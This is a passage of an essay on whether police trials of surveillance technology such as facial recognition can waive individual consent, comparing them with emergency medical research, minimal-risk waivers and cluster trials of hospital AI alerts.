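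In emergency medicine, the FDA issued a public rule allowing some research without consent, and review boards then applied it to particular trials. A police force that cites this precedent but relies on its own general powers is waiving consent without a comparable public decision.

Others would ban some uses outright. Their best argument is that a test can only show whether a technology works, and the main objection to some technologies would remain even if they worked perfectly. A perfect lie detector would let border officers intrude on people's thoughts. Perfect facial recognition on every street would end anonymity in public, including for people on their way to a protest or a clinic. If no result could make such a use acceptable, testing it would burden the people in the test for no purpose.

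A ban also has drawbacks. It might prevent the police from finding a kidnapped child, and it could outlast the problems that led to it. Legislators can avoid some of these drawbacks by banning a particular use rather than a whole technology, as the EU has done with police use of live facial recognition in public places. They can also learn from experience. Santa Cruz, California, was an early adopter of software that predicted where crimes would occur, and it banned the software in 2020. Testing is worthwhile only for uses that the public might accept if the results were good, so legislators should decide which uses those are before the police start testing.

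### Trials of whole districts

Cameras in a town centre affect everyone who goes there, so cluster trials may be a closer medical comparison than emergency research. In a cluster trial, researchers assign whole hospitals, districts or towns to different treatments or policies. Researchers often test public-health measures this way because people cannot choose them individually, as when a town adds fluoride to its water supply.

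The ordinary US consent waiver for minimal-risk studies also requires that the study could not practicably be done without it, and that waiving consent does not violate participants' rights and welfare. Largent and colleagues report that 8.8% of pragmatic trials (which test treatments in everyday care) published between 2014 and 2019 used such a waiver. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, a survey of guidelines, leaves out emergency research because that research rests on different ethical principles. The emergency rule allows serious risk if the patient might benefit, whereas the ordinary waiver requires minimal risk but does not require that each participant benefit.

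Hospitals already test AI under ordinary waivers of consent. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* is the plan for a trial in four South Korean hospitals. The researchers gave three reasons for not asking patients for consent. The software adds little risk because doctors remain free to ignore it, the waiver does not harm patients' rights or welfare because they still get standard care, and asking every patient would be impractical and could bias the results. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* describes a trial of an alert in patients' electronic records that relied on similar reasons, including that staff did not have to respond.

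Only some of this reasoning transfers to a trial of facial recognition. Asking everyone in a town centre for consent would certainly be impractical, and leaving out those who refused could bias the results. Officers can also ignore an alert, though in London they tended to act on it. But a hospital alert leads at worst to an unnecessary check or treatment, while a police alert can lead to officers holding someone in the street, which is more than a minimal interference with that person's rights.

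Software that spots people on railway tracks fits the hospital model much better. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* describes a framework by Rose and Shapiro for deciding whether doctors need patients' consent to use an AI tool or can just tell them about it. The choice depends on how independently the tool acts, how far it departs from normal practice, how much it interacts with the patient, how risky it is and how much work it would take to ask for consent. A tool that alerts station staff to check a camera scores low on most of these, so a clear notice on the platform might be enough. Using a tool to decide whom an officer should stop would need far more justification.

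A district trial that chose town centres at random would produce better evidence than most police pilots have. Residents could discuss the plan beforehand, and their elected representatives could approve or reject it.

But the district is the wrong unit for judging what happens after an alert. Thousands of people each bear a tiny burden, but someone whom officers hold by mistake is seriously affected by a test they never agreed to, as a patient in an emergency trial might be. Even in a trial that otherwise follows the public-health model, that person needs the individual protections of emergency research, including a prompt explanation and an independent committee that can pause the test.
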